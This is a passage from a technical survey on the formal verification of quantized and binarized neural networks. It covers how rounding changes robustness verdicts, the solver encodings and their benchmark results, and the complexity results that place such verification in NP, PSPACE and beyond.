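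The shift and the clipping also turn the ReLU, which has two linear pieces over the real numbers, into a staircase with up to 2^N levels. Even when a neuron is known to be on, its output is no longer a linear function of its input. Solving one linear program per activation pattern, which worked for ACAS Xu, is therefore no longer exact.

### A property that holds, fails and holds again

Giving the integers more bits does not guarantee that a verdict on the real-valued network carries over to the integer one. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) gives a small counterexample with one input and two outputs. The bottom output copies the input. The top output ignores the input. It starts from the constant 1/2, multiplies it by 3/2, subtracts the result from 1, multiplies by 3/2 again, and then multiplies by 8. One fractional bit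 is enough to store every weight exactly, so any differences between the real-valued and integer networks come from digits cut off during the computation.

| Fractional bits | After × 3/2 | After subtracting from 1 | After × 3/2 | Top output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3 |
| Real numbers | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3 |

The network chooses the class with the larger output. For the input 3/2, it chooses the top class. If the input may change by up to 1, the bottom output can reach 5/2, which is less than 3 and 4 but more than 2. The network is therefore robust with one or three fractional bits, but not with two.

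The opposite pattern occurs at the input 9/2 when the correct class is the bottom one and the input may change by up to 2. The bottom output can then fall to 5/2, so the network is robust with two fractional bits but not with one or three. A counterexample at one precision is also not always a counterexample at another. The input 7/2 is a counterexample with one fractional bit, where the top output is 4, but not with three fractional bits, where the top output is 3.

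Giacobbe and colleagues tested how often this matters by training a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network had layers of 784, 64, 32 and 10 neurons, and they quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits. They then compared the exact verdict for each quantized version with Reluplex's verdict for the real-valued network, allowing every pixel to change by one or two of its 255 grey levels. All the tools finished on 244 images.

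| Bits | Accuracy | Real network robust, quantized one not | Quantized network robust, real one not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The 25% at 6 bits overstates the danger. The real-valued network was robust on 91.4% of the images, but the 6-bit network classified only 73.4% correctly even with unchanged pixels. At least 18 of the 25 percentage points must therefore come from images that the 6-bit network gets wrong without any attack, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal. At 9 and 10 bits, the verdicts differ on one image in each direction. For a network like this one, the real-valued verdict is a good guide to the 10-bit version, though not a proof. The non-monotonic pattern also appeared on real images, some of which were safe from attack at 7 bits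 but not at 9 or 10.

Testing cannot fully replace proof for these networks. A standard gradient-based attack missed about a tenth of the vulnerable images at 7 bits, but none at 10 bits.

Bit width can affect properties other than robustness. In a second experiment, Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' maths scores, then put two copies of it into one formula to find how much the prediction could change if only the student's gender changed. The largest possible change was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 at 6 bits, although the average error hardly changed.

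### Regrouping the sums

Giacobbe and colleagues obtained their exact verdicts by writing the network as a bit-vector formula and passing it to Boolector, an SMT solver. A direct translation adds a neuron's terms one at a time, as the hardware does. With that encoding, the median check took 3 hours and 25 minutes at 6 bits, and every check at a larger width exceeded the 16-hour limit. The researchers then split each sum repeatedly into halves. The median fell to 18 minutes at 6 bits, and Boolector could handle 10 bits, with a median of about nine hours. The solvers Z3, CVC4 and Yices failed even at 6 bits with either encoding.

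This rewriting is valid because integer addition, unlike floating-point addition, is associative. Small integers thus help a verifier both by needing fewer bits and by letting it rearrange the arithmetic.

Even so, 18 minutes per image is slow for a network of this size. Of the 890 neurons the paper counts, 784 are input pixels and only 106 compute anything. On a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, the method took a median of 3 hours and 39 minutes at 6 bits and timed out on every image at 7 bits.

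### Finding the ranges before solving

Henzinger and colleagues prove that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard for a certain class of specifications. Their method keeps the bit-vector formula but simplifies it before solving. They first run an interval analysis that follows the quantized arithmetic. In the example neuron, if each integer input may change by 1, the inputs lie in [9, 11] and [7, 9], the sum lies between 98 and 134, and the output lies between 6 and 8. They use such ranges for the first two of three simplifications.

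- **Removing dead branches.** Clipping has three cases: below the range, within it and above it. The example neuron can never reach 0 or 63, so the formula needs only the middle case.
- **Minimal bit widths.** A general rule reserves 14 bits for the sum of two 6-bit products. Here 9 are enough.
- **Sharing multiplications.** If the same input feeds one weight of 3 and another of 6, the second product is the first one shifted by a bit. Repeated or related weights are much more common with 6 bits than with 32.

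They tested the result on a 6-bit MNIST classifier. The attack radius is the number of grey levels by which every pixel may change.

| Attack radius | Images | Solved with the earlier encoding | Solved with the three techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 1 | 54 |

The median time for a solved image dropped from 2,798 seconds to 5. Both columns use the same underlying SAT solver, so the change of encoding explains the gain. To find out which technique was responsible, Henzinger and colleagues switched them off one at a time:

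| Switched off | Solved, out of 391 | Total time for solved images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 318 | 7.9 hours |
| Sharing multiplications | 316 | 7.7 hours |
| Minimal bit widths | 315 | 5.1 hours |
| Removing dead branches | 88 | 83.2 hours |
| Interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 hours |

Almost all of the gain comes from removing branches, which requires the interval analysis. With branch removal off, the remaining techniques did slightly worse than the earlier encoding, which solved 115 images in total. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that the narrower variables and shared products create extra links between parts of the formula, which hinder the quick local search that Boolector tries before bit-blasting. Infinite-precision verifiers also benefit from removing branches when bounds show that a ReLU is stable.

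The size of the network behind these results is uncertain. Henzinger and colleagues describe it as 784-64-32-10, with 52,650 parameters. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses two networks from that project for comparison and lists both as 784-64-10, without the layer of 32. When Zhang and colleagues reran the tool on the MNIST network at radius 4, it solved 54.6% of the images, close to the published 55.7%. On a 784-64-32-10 network that they trained, it solved 42% at radius 1 and none at radius 3 or 4. The rise from 1 to 54 was probably measured on the smaller network, which has only 74 neurons besides its inputs.

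### Integers in place of bits

QVIP, the tool of Zhang and colleagues, encodes the network as an integer linear program (a set of linear inequalities over whole-number variables) instead of using bit-vectors, and passes it to the optimiser Gurobi. Each possible output value of a neuron gets a yes-or-no variable, and interval analysis removes the values that the neuron cannot reach. On a single thread with two hours per image, QVIP solved every image at radius 4 on the 784-64-10 network. On the 784-64-32-10 network it solved 20%, while the bit-vector tool had solved none.

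One variable per value becomes expensive as the number of bits grows, since an 8-bit output has 256 values. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, found a more compact description. If v is the exact value and q the integer it rounds to, then

q − v ≤ 0.5 and v − q < 0.5.

These two inequalities are enough to capture a neuron's rounding completely, however many bits the network uses, because the sum before the rounding is exact and linear. In the SoftSign formula, rounding took thousands of circuit elements per operation. Here, only the clipping still needs yes-or-no variables. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) describes a newer alternative to *QVIP*'s one-variable-per-value approach, meant for hardware that minimises the energy of a system of two-valued spins. It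 numbers the levels of the staircase in binary, so a neuron with 64 levels needs six spins.

Huang and colleagues built their encoding into a tool called EQV. It reproduces the scheme that PyTorch uses, in which the scale can be any real number instead of a power of two. EQV combines three methods: a gradient-based search for counterexamples, bound propagation through Marabou, and integer programming for whatever remains. The largest network they tried has two hidden layers of 512 neurons and about 669,000 weights. With 30 minutes per image, the results on MNIST were:

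| Attack radius | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| 8 | 16% | 2% | 82% |
| 12 | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| 16 | 0% | 22% | 78% |

Range analysis again accounted for most of the improvement. At radius 4 with five minutes per image, integer programming alone timed out on 97 of 100 images. Adding bound propagation reduced the timeouts to 16, and adding the counterexample search reduced them to 15. At radius 8, where the ranges are wider and rule out fewer cases, all three methods together still timed out on 87. Running the integer programming and bound propagation on 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%.

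Huang and colleagues also verified real-valued versions of four of their networks. Verification left a larger share of images undecided for the quantized versions, which suggests that stepwise rounding makes verification harder even when the sums are exact.

### Fewer bits do not always make it easier

Giacobbe and colleagues found that each extra bit made their solver noticeably slower. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues tested QVIP on networks with the same layer sizes, and at radius 4 it solved 45% of the images at 4 bits, 24% at 6 bits, and all of them at 8 and 10 bits. The average time at 8 and 10 bits was below one second.

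The explanation probably lies in the networks themselves. Zhang and colleagues trained each network at its own bit width instead of quantizing a finished one. Accuracy barely changed with the number of bits, but the networks with more bits were considerably more robust. An image far from any decision boundary is easy to prove safe, and a counterexample is usually easy to find when the perturbation radius extends well past the boundary. The hard cases are close to the largest radius at which the network is still robust. The distance to the boundary can therefore affect the difficulty of verification more than the number of bits does, at least when the encoding does not represent every bit explicitly.

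### Networks with one-bit neurons

Binarized networks are the extreme case of quantization, in which every neuron outputs 0 or 1 and every weight is +1 or −1 (or 0, if training has removed the connection). A neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias is at least 0. For example, a neuron with weights +1, −1 and +1 and a bias of −1 outputs 1 exactly when at least two of these three statements are true: x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1. Because each neuron only checks whether enough such statements are true, a SAT solver, which works only with true-or-false variables, can handle it without any model of rounding.

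Standard SAT solvers accept only clauses, and translating each counting rule into clauses makes the formula much larger. A few hundred neurons can produce millions of clauses (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*). In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) instead modified a SAT solver to apply the counting rules directly, which made verification more than a hundred times faster. In the example above, once the solver knows that x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it can conclude that the output is 0 without knowing x₃.

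Jia and Rinard then compared their system with published results for an exact verifier of real-valued networks. Both groups had used the same layer sizes and trained their networks to be robust and easy to verify. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs, and ε is again a fraction of the brightness range. The figures are for the larger of two convolutional designs. "Verified" is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly after any permitted change.

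| Task | Binarized: accuracy | Verified | Time per image | Real-valued: accuracy | Verified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 97.5% | 91.7% | 0.11 s | 99.0% | 95.6% | 157 s |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 96.4% | 77.6% | 0.12 s | 97.5% | 59.6% | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 47.4% | 30.5% | 0.18 s | 61.4% | 41.4% | 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 35.0% | 22.6% | 0.18 s | 42.8% | 19.8% | 422 s |

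Across both designs, the binarized networks were 338 to 2,440 times faster to verify, and none of their checks timed out. The larger CIFAR-10 network has about 62,000 neurons, judging by its layer sizes, so exact reasoning about bits can be very fast on a network of that size.

The speed comes with lower accuracy, especially on photographs, and looks less impressive beside newer results for real-valued networks. At ε = 8/255, α,β-CROWN recently verified about 35% of CIFAR-10 images on real-valued networks with 57% accuracy, compared with 22.6% of images on a binarized network with 35% accuracy. The difference is even larger at ε = 2/255.

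In *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020) extended Marabou to handle networks that mix one-bit and ordinary layers.

### Training a network for its verifier

Much of the speed that Jia and Rinard achieved came from training. Setting weights to zero shortens the counting rules, but it matters where the zeros are. The usual method set 81% of an MNIST network's weights to zero, but only 16% of those in the first convolutional layer. A new method spread the zeros more evenly, reaching 91% in that layer and 84% overall. The average solving time over 40 images fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, and accuracy dropped by 0.2 percentage points.

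Larger networks needed a second measure, a penalty during training that keeps the thresholds in the counting rules small. With a low threshold, a few known inputs are often enough to determine a neuron's output. On the larger MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the penalty cut the average checking time from 2,443 seconds, with some checks stopped at the one-hour limit, to 0.005 seconds. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, accuracy fell much further, from 53.9% to 35.2%, although the network resisted attacks better.

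These gains are far larger than the hundredfold improvement from the new solver, but they require retraining the network. Without retraining, verifiers can fail to find proofs, as every tool did on the binarized traffic-sign networks at VNN-COMP 2026.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

The simple counting rules also make it easier to check a solver's "safe" verdicts. Yang and colleagues built a solver that writes out a proof of each such verdict, and a formally verified checker for these proofs. Their benchmark has 960 robustness questions about binarized networks, of which 125 have no counterexample. The solver settled each of the 125 within 500 seconds, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs in time. Translating the networks into ordinary clauses yielded only 77 confirmed proofs. While developing the checker, the researchers found a bug in their solver that would have been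 hard to catch with conventional testing.

They can also estimate how many inputs in a region violate the specification, which is more informative than a single counterexample when some violations are almost inevitable. Their tools produced certified estimates for 827 of the 960 questions, compared with 41 for the earlier method. They say that no fully verified proof checker exists for the mainstream verifiers of real-valued networks.

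### How far the sizes still differ

The table compares network sizes, leaving out input pixels. The counts for the two convolutional networks are estimates from their layer sizes.

| Tool or team | Arithmetic | Neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | 6 to 10 bits | 106 | median of 18 minutes to 9 hours per image |
| QVIP | 6 bits | 106 | 20% of images solved at radius 4 |
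| EQV | PyTorch integers | 1,034 | 89% solved at radius 4, 18% at radius 8 |
| Jia and Rinard | 1 bit | about 62,000 | every image solved, 0.18 s on average |
| α,β-CROWN, 2026 | real numbers | about 13.5 million | all 18 properties proved |

EQV's largest network has about 669,000 weights, whereas ESBMC did not prove any property of a Lipschitz-bounded network with more than 77 parameters. The tasks differ, but bit-precision alone cannot explain a gap this large. With exact integer sums and range analysis, a verifier can account for every rounding step in a network much larger than general software checkers can handle.

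The infinite-precision tools still handle networks with about 13,000 times as many neurons as EQV does, and about 200 times as many as Jia and Rinard's method. Rounding is only part of the reason. EQV dates from 2023 and uses a general-purpose optimiser on ordinary processors, while α,β-CROWN has had years of competition and runs on GPUs. Some of the 18 properties also let only one pixel change, whereas EQV's tests let every pixel change. Nobody appears to have put comparable effort into branch and bound for quantized networks, so it is unclear from these results how much of the remaining gap rounding causes.

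## The proof that quantized networks are harder to verify, and what it covers

Better tools might close the rest of the gap in scale, unless bit-precise verification is inherently harder. Manino and colleagues suggest that infinite-precision verifiers may be solving a fundamentally easier problem. The main theoretical evidence comes from Henzinger and colleagues, who proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard and concluded that the gap is not solely due to inefficient tools. Their theorem holds despite small errors in the details of the proof, but its hard cases need numbers with far more bits than any processor handles.

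### NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the length of the input in the worst case. An algorithm takes polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of that length.

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. In verification, the question is whether a counterexample exists, and the natural certificate is the counterexample. A "no" answer means the network is safe, and nobody knows of a type of short certificate that works for every "no".

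PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every NP problem is also in PSPACE, because a computer can try all the certificates one at a time, reusing the same memory. Most researchers expect PSPACE to be larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses, each with three parts, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. The standard PSPACE-complete problem adds alternating quantifiers, as in "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ there is an x₄ …". An obvious certificate for such a formula would have to list a value of x₄ for every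 combination of x₁ and x₃, and that list grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Why real-valued ReLU networks are NP-complete

Katz and colleagues published the first proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, together with Reluplex. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired flaws in both halves of that proof.

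To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate. But a counterexample to a real-valued network is a list of real numbers, and their proof didn't show that these numbers have short descriptions. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU, or 300 bits for an ACAS Xu network. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and verifying it is a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. So verification takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded, however many inputs and linear neurons the network has. The ReLUs cause the difficulty, and having infinitely many possible inputs doesn't add to it.

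To show that the problem is NP-hard, they translated 3-SAT formulas into networks. One of their constructions needs only a single hidden layer and a single output. It gives each variable xᵢ, which may take any value from 0 to 1, two ReLUs whose sum is the distance of xᵢ from 1/2:

ReLU(1/2 − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2).

This sum is at most 1/2 and reaches 1/2 only at 0 and 1. Each clause gets one more ReLU, which acts as a penalty. For "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" it is

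ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)),

which equals 1 if all three parts are false and 0 if at least one is true. The output y is the sum of the distances minus the penalties. With three variables and this one clause, y behaves as follows:

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Sum of distances | Penalty | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/2 | 0 | 3/2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The output y can reach 3/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and the clause holds. A verifier that can decide whether y ever equals 3/2 can therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable. For n variables and m clauses, the target output is n/2 and the network has 2n + m ReLUs.

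Sälzer and Lange also found that the problem stays NP-hard even if all weights and biases come from a set of three numbers, namely zero, any one positive number and any one negative number.

### The theorem of Henzinger and colleagues

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verification is PSPACE-hard for networks that compute with fixed-point integers, in the multiply, shift and clip scheme described earlier, even with no restriction on the network's inputs. The theorem assumes that the specification treats each output as a row of bits, and may combine rows with bitwise AND, OR and NOT and test whether two rows are equal. It also assumes that the width of the numbers is part of the problem and is written in binary, so a width of 1,024 takes only 11 bits to write down.

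This specification language can also express the usual properties. An extra output neuron can test whether one score is at least as high as another by computing the difference and shifting away everything except the sign bit. The specification then only has to require that this output is 0.

The proof translates quantified formulas into networks. Take the formula "for every x₁ there is an x₂ with x₁ ≠ x₂", which is true because x₂ can always be the opposite of x₁. The corresponding network uses two-bit numbers, with one column of bits for each value of x₁:

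| | Column for x₁ = 0 | Column for x₁ = 1 | Where the row comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | a constant that the network outputs |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | an input that the solver may choose |
| x₁ XOR x₂ | 1 | 1 | required by the specification |

One part of the network outputs the constant 01, which lists the two values of x₁. A second part passes on a two-bit input, which is a rule for choosing x₂ from x₁. The input 00 means "always 0", 01 means "the same as x₁", 10 means "the opposite of x₁" and 11 means "always 1". The specification requires the bitwise XOR of the constant and the input (1 where the bits differ) to be 11, so that x₁ ≠ x₂ for both values of x₁. Only the input 10 satisfies this. A solver looking for such an input is therefore looking for a rule that makes the formula true.

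The network builds the constant 01 from the row 11. Shifting 11 right by one place gives 01, shifting it by two places gives 00, and subtracting the second result from the first gives 01. (The formula for the second shift in the paper's appendix would give one place here instead of two. It should be 2^(u+1), where u is the number of "for every" variables that come earlier.) The row 11 comes from another input. The specification forces that input to be all ones by requiring that the first bit is 1 and that a 1 always follows a 1. The proof constructs the row this way because writing out a very long row of ones in the specification would take too much space.

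Reversing the quantifiers gives "There is an x₂ such that for every x₁, x₁ ≠ x₂", which is false because one fixed x₂ cannot differ from both 0 and 1. Since x₂ cannot depend on x₁, the network reads only the first bit of the input and copies it into both columns. The row for x₂ is then 00 or 11, its XOR with 01 is 01 or 10, and no input satisfies the specification. The network can force x₂ to be the same in both columns because its shifts move bits from one column to another, whereas bitwise operations handle each column separately.

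### Why the numbers must be exponentially wide

Two "for every" variables give four columns, and the network outputs the constants 0101 and 0011. Each additional variable doubles the number of columns.

| "For every" variables | Width of the numbers in bits | Bits needed to state the width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 31 |

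The translation stays short because, with k variables of this kind, each part of the network has at most 2k + 4 neurons, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and the bit width 2^k is written in binary. But running the network for k = 30 would require registers of about a billion bits.

Any proof that the problem is PSPACE-hard needs very wide numbers, unless NP and PSPACE are the same. If the width were at most polynomial in the size of the network, a counterexample would be short, and a computer could check it in polynomial time by running the network and evaluating the specification. That would put the problem in NP.

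According to the table, networks at practical bit widths have room for few "for every" variables, with three at 8 bits and five at 32 bits. You can turn a formula with five such variables into an ordinary formula by writing out one copy for each of the 32 combinations of their values. The result is at most about 32 times as long, and finding a solution to it is an NP problem, so these formulas don't have the difficulty that sets PSPACE apart from NP.

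Henzinger and colleagues acknowledged that their result is limited because its specification language is more expressive than the most common properties need. Those properties combine inequalities between outputs and do not require operations on whole rows of bits.

### Networks already in a fixed format

In May 2026, Alsmann and colleagues worked out how the complexity of verification depends on the arithmetic and the specification language. Their linear specifications are lists of linear inequalities, and their bit-vector specifications use the same bitwise operations as the 2021 theorem.

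Verification is provably NP-complete under both kinds of specification when the network's weights are already in a finite format. To show that it is in NP, it is enough to guess an input, run the network and check the output, without activation patterns or linear programs. This works for fixed-point and floating-point numbers and for any rounding rule, because running the network reproduces every rounding exactly. The guessed input is a short certificate because each of its numbers takes no more space than one weight.

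NP-hardness again follows by reduction from 3-SAT. The networks in the reduction use only numbers such as 0, 1/2 and 1, which any sensible number format stores exactly, and the format needs only enough bits to count the clauses.

A second setting leads to different results. Here the network has rational weights and the format is a separate part of the problem, with its width stated in binary. Alsmann and colleagues motivate this with a network that someone downloads together with advice on the precision to use. Their results, including the earlier ones they build on, are:

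| Network and arithmetic | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Rational weights, exact arithmetic | NP-complete | not considered |
| Weights already in a finite format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational weights, fixed-point format stated separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, floating-point format stated separately, constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
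| Rational weights, any floating-point format stated separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME, exact class open |

The "PSPACE-complete" entries required a new upper bound, since Henzinger and colleagues had shown only that the problem is at least as hard as PSPACE. The proof uses a machine that reads all the numbers one bit at a time, starting from the least significant. Adding two fixed-point numbers this way requires storing only the carry, as in addition by hand. The machine can therefore check a computation on billion-bit numbers while storing little more than a carry and a rounding record for each operation, a guess of the activation pattern, and its current position.

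This scheme fails for floating-point addition when the exponents can be huge. Lining up the two significands requires a shift equal to the difference between the exponents, so the machine would have to store exponentially many bits. If the exponent width is constant, the largest possible shift is also constant, and the method works. For general floating-point formats, the best known upper bound is NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose certificates may be exponentially long. Whether the problem is that hard remains open. The open case involves only formats whose exponents can grow without limit, which excludes single and double precision.

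Citing Henzinger and colleagues is also not quite enough to establish the lower bound for these entries, because their networks can shift a number by exponentially many places in one step. In the 2026 paper, a network has only rational weights, and a weight that caused such a shift would be exponentially long. Weights of 1/2, which shift a number by one place, are probably enough for a different proof of the same bound.

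### Specification language or width?

Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to the quantized network, because checking a bit-vector specification without a network is in NP. Alsmann and colleagues write in their introduction that it comes from the richer specification language, not from quantization.

The table supports neither explanation on its own. When the weights are already in a finite format, the problem stays in NP even with bit-vector specifications, so the specification language cannot be the whole cause. The PSPACE results appear only when the problem also states the width in binary. The proof needs all three parts of the worked example together: the width supplies one column for each combination of the "for every" variables, the network moves bits between columns, and the specification applies the formula in every column.

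Alsmann and colleagues say that linear specifications stay in NP when the problem states the width in binary, but their proof has a gap. The procedure again guesses an input and runs the network, so they have to show that some satisfying input is short even if the format allows millions of digits. They use a standard theorem that a linear program with short coefficients has a short solution if it has any. They obtain the linear program by fixing the activation pattern, but that program describes exact arithmetic, and a network that rounds after every operation is not linear even when its activation pattern is fixed.

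A network with two steps shows the problem. For an input x ≥ 0, let

h = ReLU(x/2) and y = ReLU(x − 2h),

and ask whether y can be greater than 0. In exact arithmetic 2h equals x, so y is always 0 and the linear program has no solution. Now run the network in a fixed-point format with f digits after the binary point that rounds down. Halving x drops its last digit. If that digit was 1, then 2h is smaller than x by 2^−f, and y = 2^−f. Satisfying inputs therefore exist, but every one of them has a 1 in the last place and takes at least f digits to write out as a fraction. For f = 1,000,000, the problem states f in 20 bits, while the shortest satisfying input has about a million.

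This example shows a gap in the proof, but the theorem may still be true. "A 1 in the last place and zeros elsewhere" is a short description of a satisfying input, and perhaps every solvable instance has one that a computer can describe and check as briefly. A corrected proof could represent each rounding by inequalities over whole numbers, as the tool EQV does. It would also have to handle weights such as 1/3, which fills all f digits once the format has rounded it. Until someone supplies such a proof, the safe conclusion for fixed-point formats is that the linear case lies between NP and PSPACE. The upper bound still applies because the method of reading numbers bit by bit can also check linear inequalities.

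None of this affects networks whose weights are already in a finite format, because for them the proof runs the rounded network itself and the input is short from the start.

The choice between measuring the width itself and measuring the length of the number that states it is partly a matter of convention. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, count the width itself because a computer has to store all the bits of a number in memory. This seems the better measure for anyone who plans to run the network. A processor that works with 64-bit numbers needs 64-bit registers, even though the number 64 takes only seven bits to write.

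The paper's own verification problem is PSPACE-complete even by this measure and with linear specifications, but the reason is unrelated to width. A graph neural network takes a whole graph as its input, such as the accounts of a social network and the links between them. One property in the paper requires the network to flag every account that sends at least 100 messages a minute as a bot, whatever graph surrounds it. A counterexample is an entire graph, which may have exponentially many nodes, so it no longer serves as a short certificate. A feedforward network has an input of fixed length, so this difficulty does not arise.

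### Networks for which real arithmetic is the harder case

So far, rounding has left the complexity unchanged or increased it. For networks that use the exponential function, it may do the reverse.

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always terminates with the correct answer. Verifying a feedforward network in a finite format is decidable if the format fixes how the machine computes each activation function. An algorithm can then try every input, although this may take longer than the age of the universe. Over the real numbers there are infinitely many inputs, so an algorithm needs another way to cover them. For ReLU networks, it can solve a linear program for each of the finitely many activation patterns.

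The sigmoid e^x / (e^x + 1) and the function tanh have no linear pieces. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects verifying networks that use these functions to a question that the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, "for every" and "there is". He asked whether such an algorithm still exists if the statements may also use e^x, which was still an open question when the paper was written. No such algorithm exists if the statements may also use the sine function and certain constants such as π.

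An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify sigmoid networks. The equation y = e^x / (e^x + 1) is equivalent to

(e^x + 1) · y = e^x,

which uses only operations that Tarski's problem allows. The same works for tanh.

The opposite direction is more surprising. It states that a verifier able to settle every question about a certain kind of network would solve Tarski's problem. Neurons only multiply by constants, so the difficulty is to make a network multiply two variables. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and for x between 0 and 1 Isac and colleagues recover the logarithm from the inverses of the two activation functions:

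ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x),

where σ is the sigmoid. The first two terms come to ln x − ln(1 + x), and the last term removes the remainder.

That last term requires a third activation function, ln(1 + ReLU(x)), which few networks use. The equivalence with Tarski's problem therefore covers networks that may combine all three functions with ReLU. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh, the paper shows that an answer to Tarski's problem would be enough, but not that it is necessary, so exact verification might be decidable by some easier route. For example, *Verisig*, a 2018 work on systems with neural controllers, proves that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions about their parameters.

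The obstacle disappears if the verifier may be slightly wrong. Isac and colleagues use an earlier result that deciding whether an output can reach a threshold, up to an error of ε, is NP-complete for both ReLU and sigmoid networks. *Verisig* similarly makes the general problem decidable by relaxing every constraint by a small amount δ. Difficulties arise when the output comes arbitrarily close to the threshold, because closer approximations may never show whether it gets there. A program that computes in a finite format has no such cases, since each output is a definite number above, below or equal to the threshold.

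Practical verifiers can handle sigmoid networks despite Tarski's problem, because they enclose the sigmoid between straight lines and return "unknown" if the enclosure is too loose. Tarski's problem does show, however, that verifying networks over the real numbers is not always easier than verifying quantized ones. Results on graph networks support the same conclusion. Isac and colleagues note that verification over the real numbers is undecidable for some models of graph networks, whereas Sälzer and colleagues place verification of their quantized graph networks in PSPACE.

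### What the classes explain at 8 or 32 bits

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete both for a ReLU network in an 8-bit or 32-bit format and for the idealised network. The PSPACE result therefore does not explain why bit-precise tools lag behind on the networks people run.

Alsmann and colleagues go further and infer that sound tools for quantized networks are feasible with no asymptotic overhead over real-valued ones. That doesn't follow, because the time needed to solve two NP-complete problems can differ by any polynomial factor, and such a factor can make a tool too slow to use.

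ACAS Xu illustrates the effect of these factors. Since both problems are NP-complete, each can be translated into the other in polynomial time. An engineer could bit-blast a 32-bit ACAS Xu network, convert the clauses into ReLUs as in the 3-SAT construction, and give the result to α,β-CROWN as a real-valued network. At the circuit sizes published in 2009, the new network would probably have more than a hundred million ReLUs instead of 300. All the ReLUs for its variables and clauses would be unstable at the start, because each variable could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The translation is correct, and the two versions are equivalent in complexity theory, but it is almost certainly useless for verifying the network.

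The complexity classes also don't reflect how much of the problem a solver can settle in one step. The rounded ACAS Xu problem has fewer cases, with 2^160 possible inputs against 2^300 activation patterns, but running the network checks only one input at a time. One linear program covers every input with a given pattern, and a good bound covers a vast number of patterns. The proof that the fixed-format problem is in NP relies on running the network on one input, which can confirm a counterexample but can't show that none exists.

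Large instances of NP-complete problems such as SAT may still be solvable. In Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, MIT complexity theorist Ryan Williams points out that solvers handle SAT fairly well in practice and that verification tools now depend on it.

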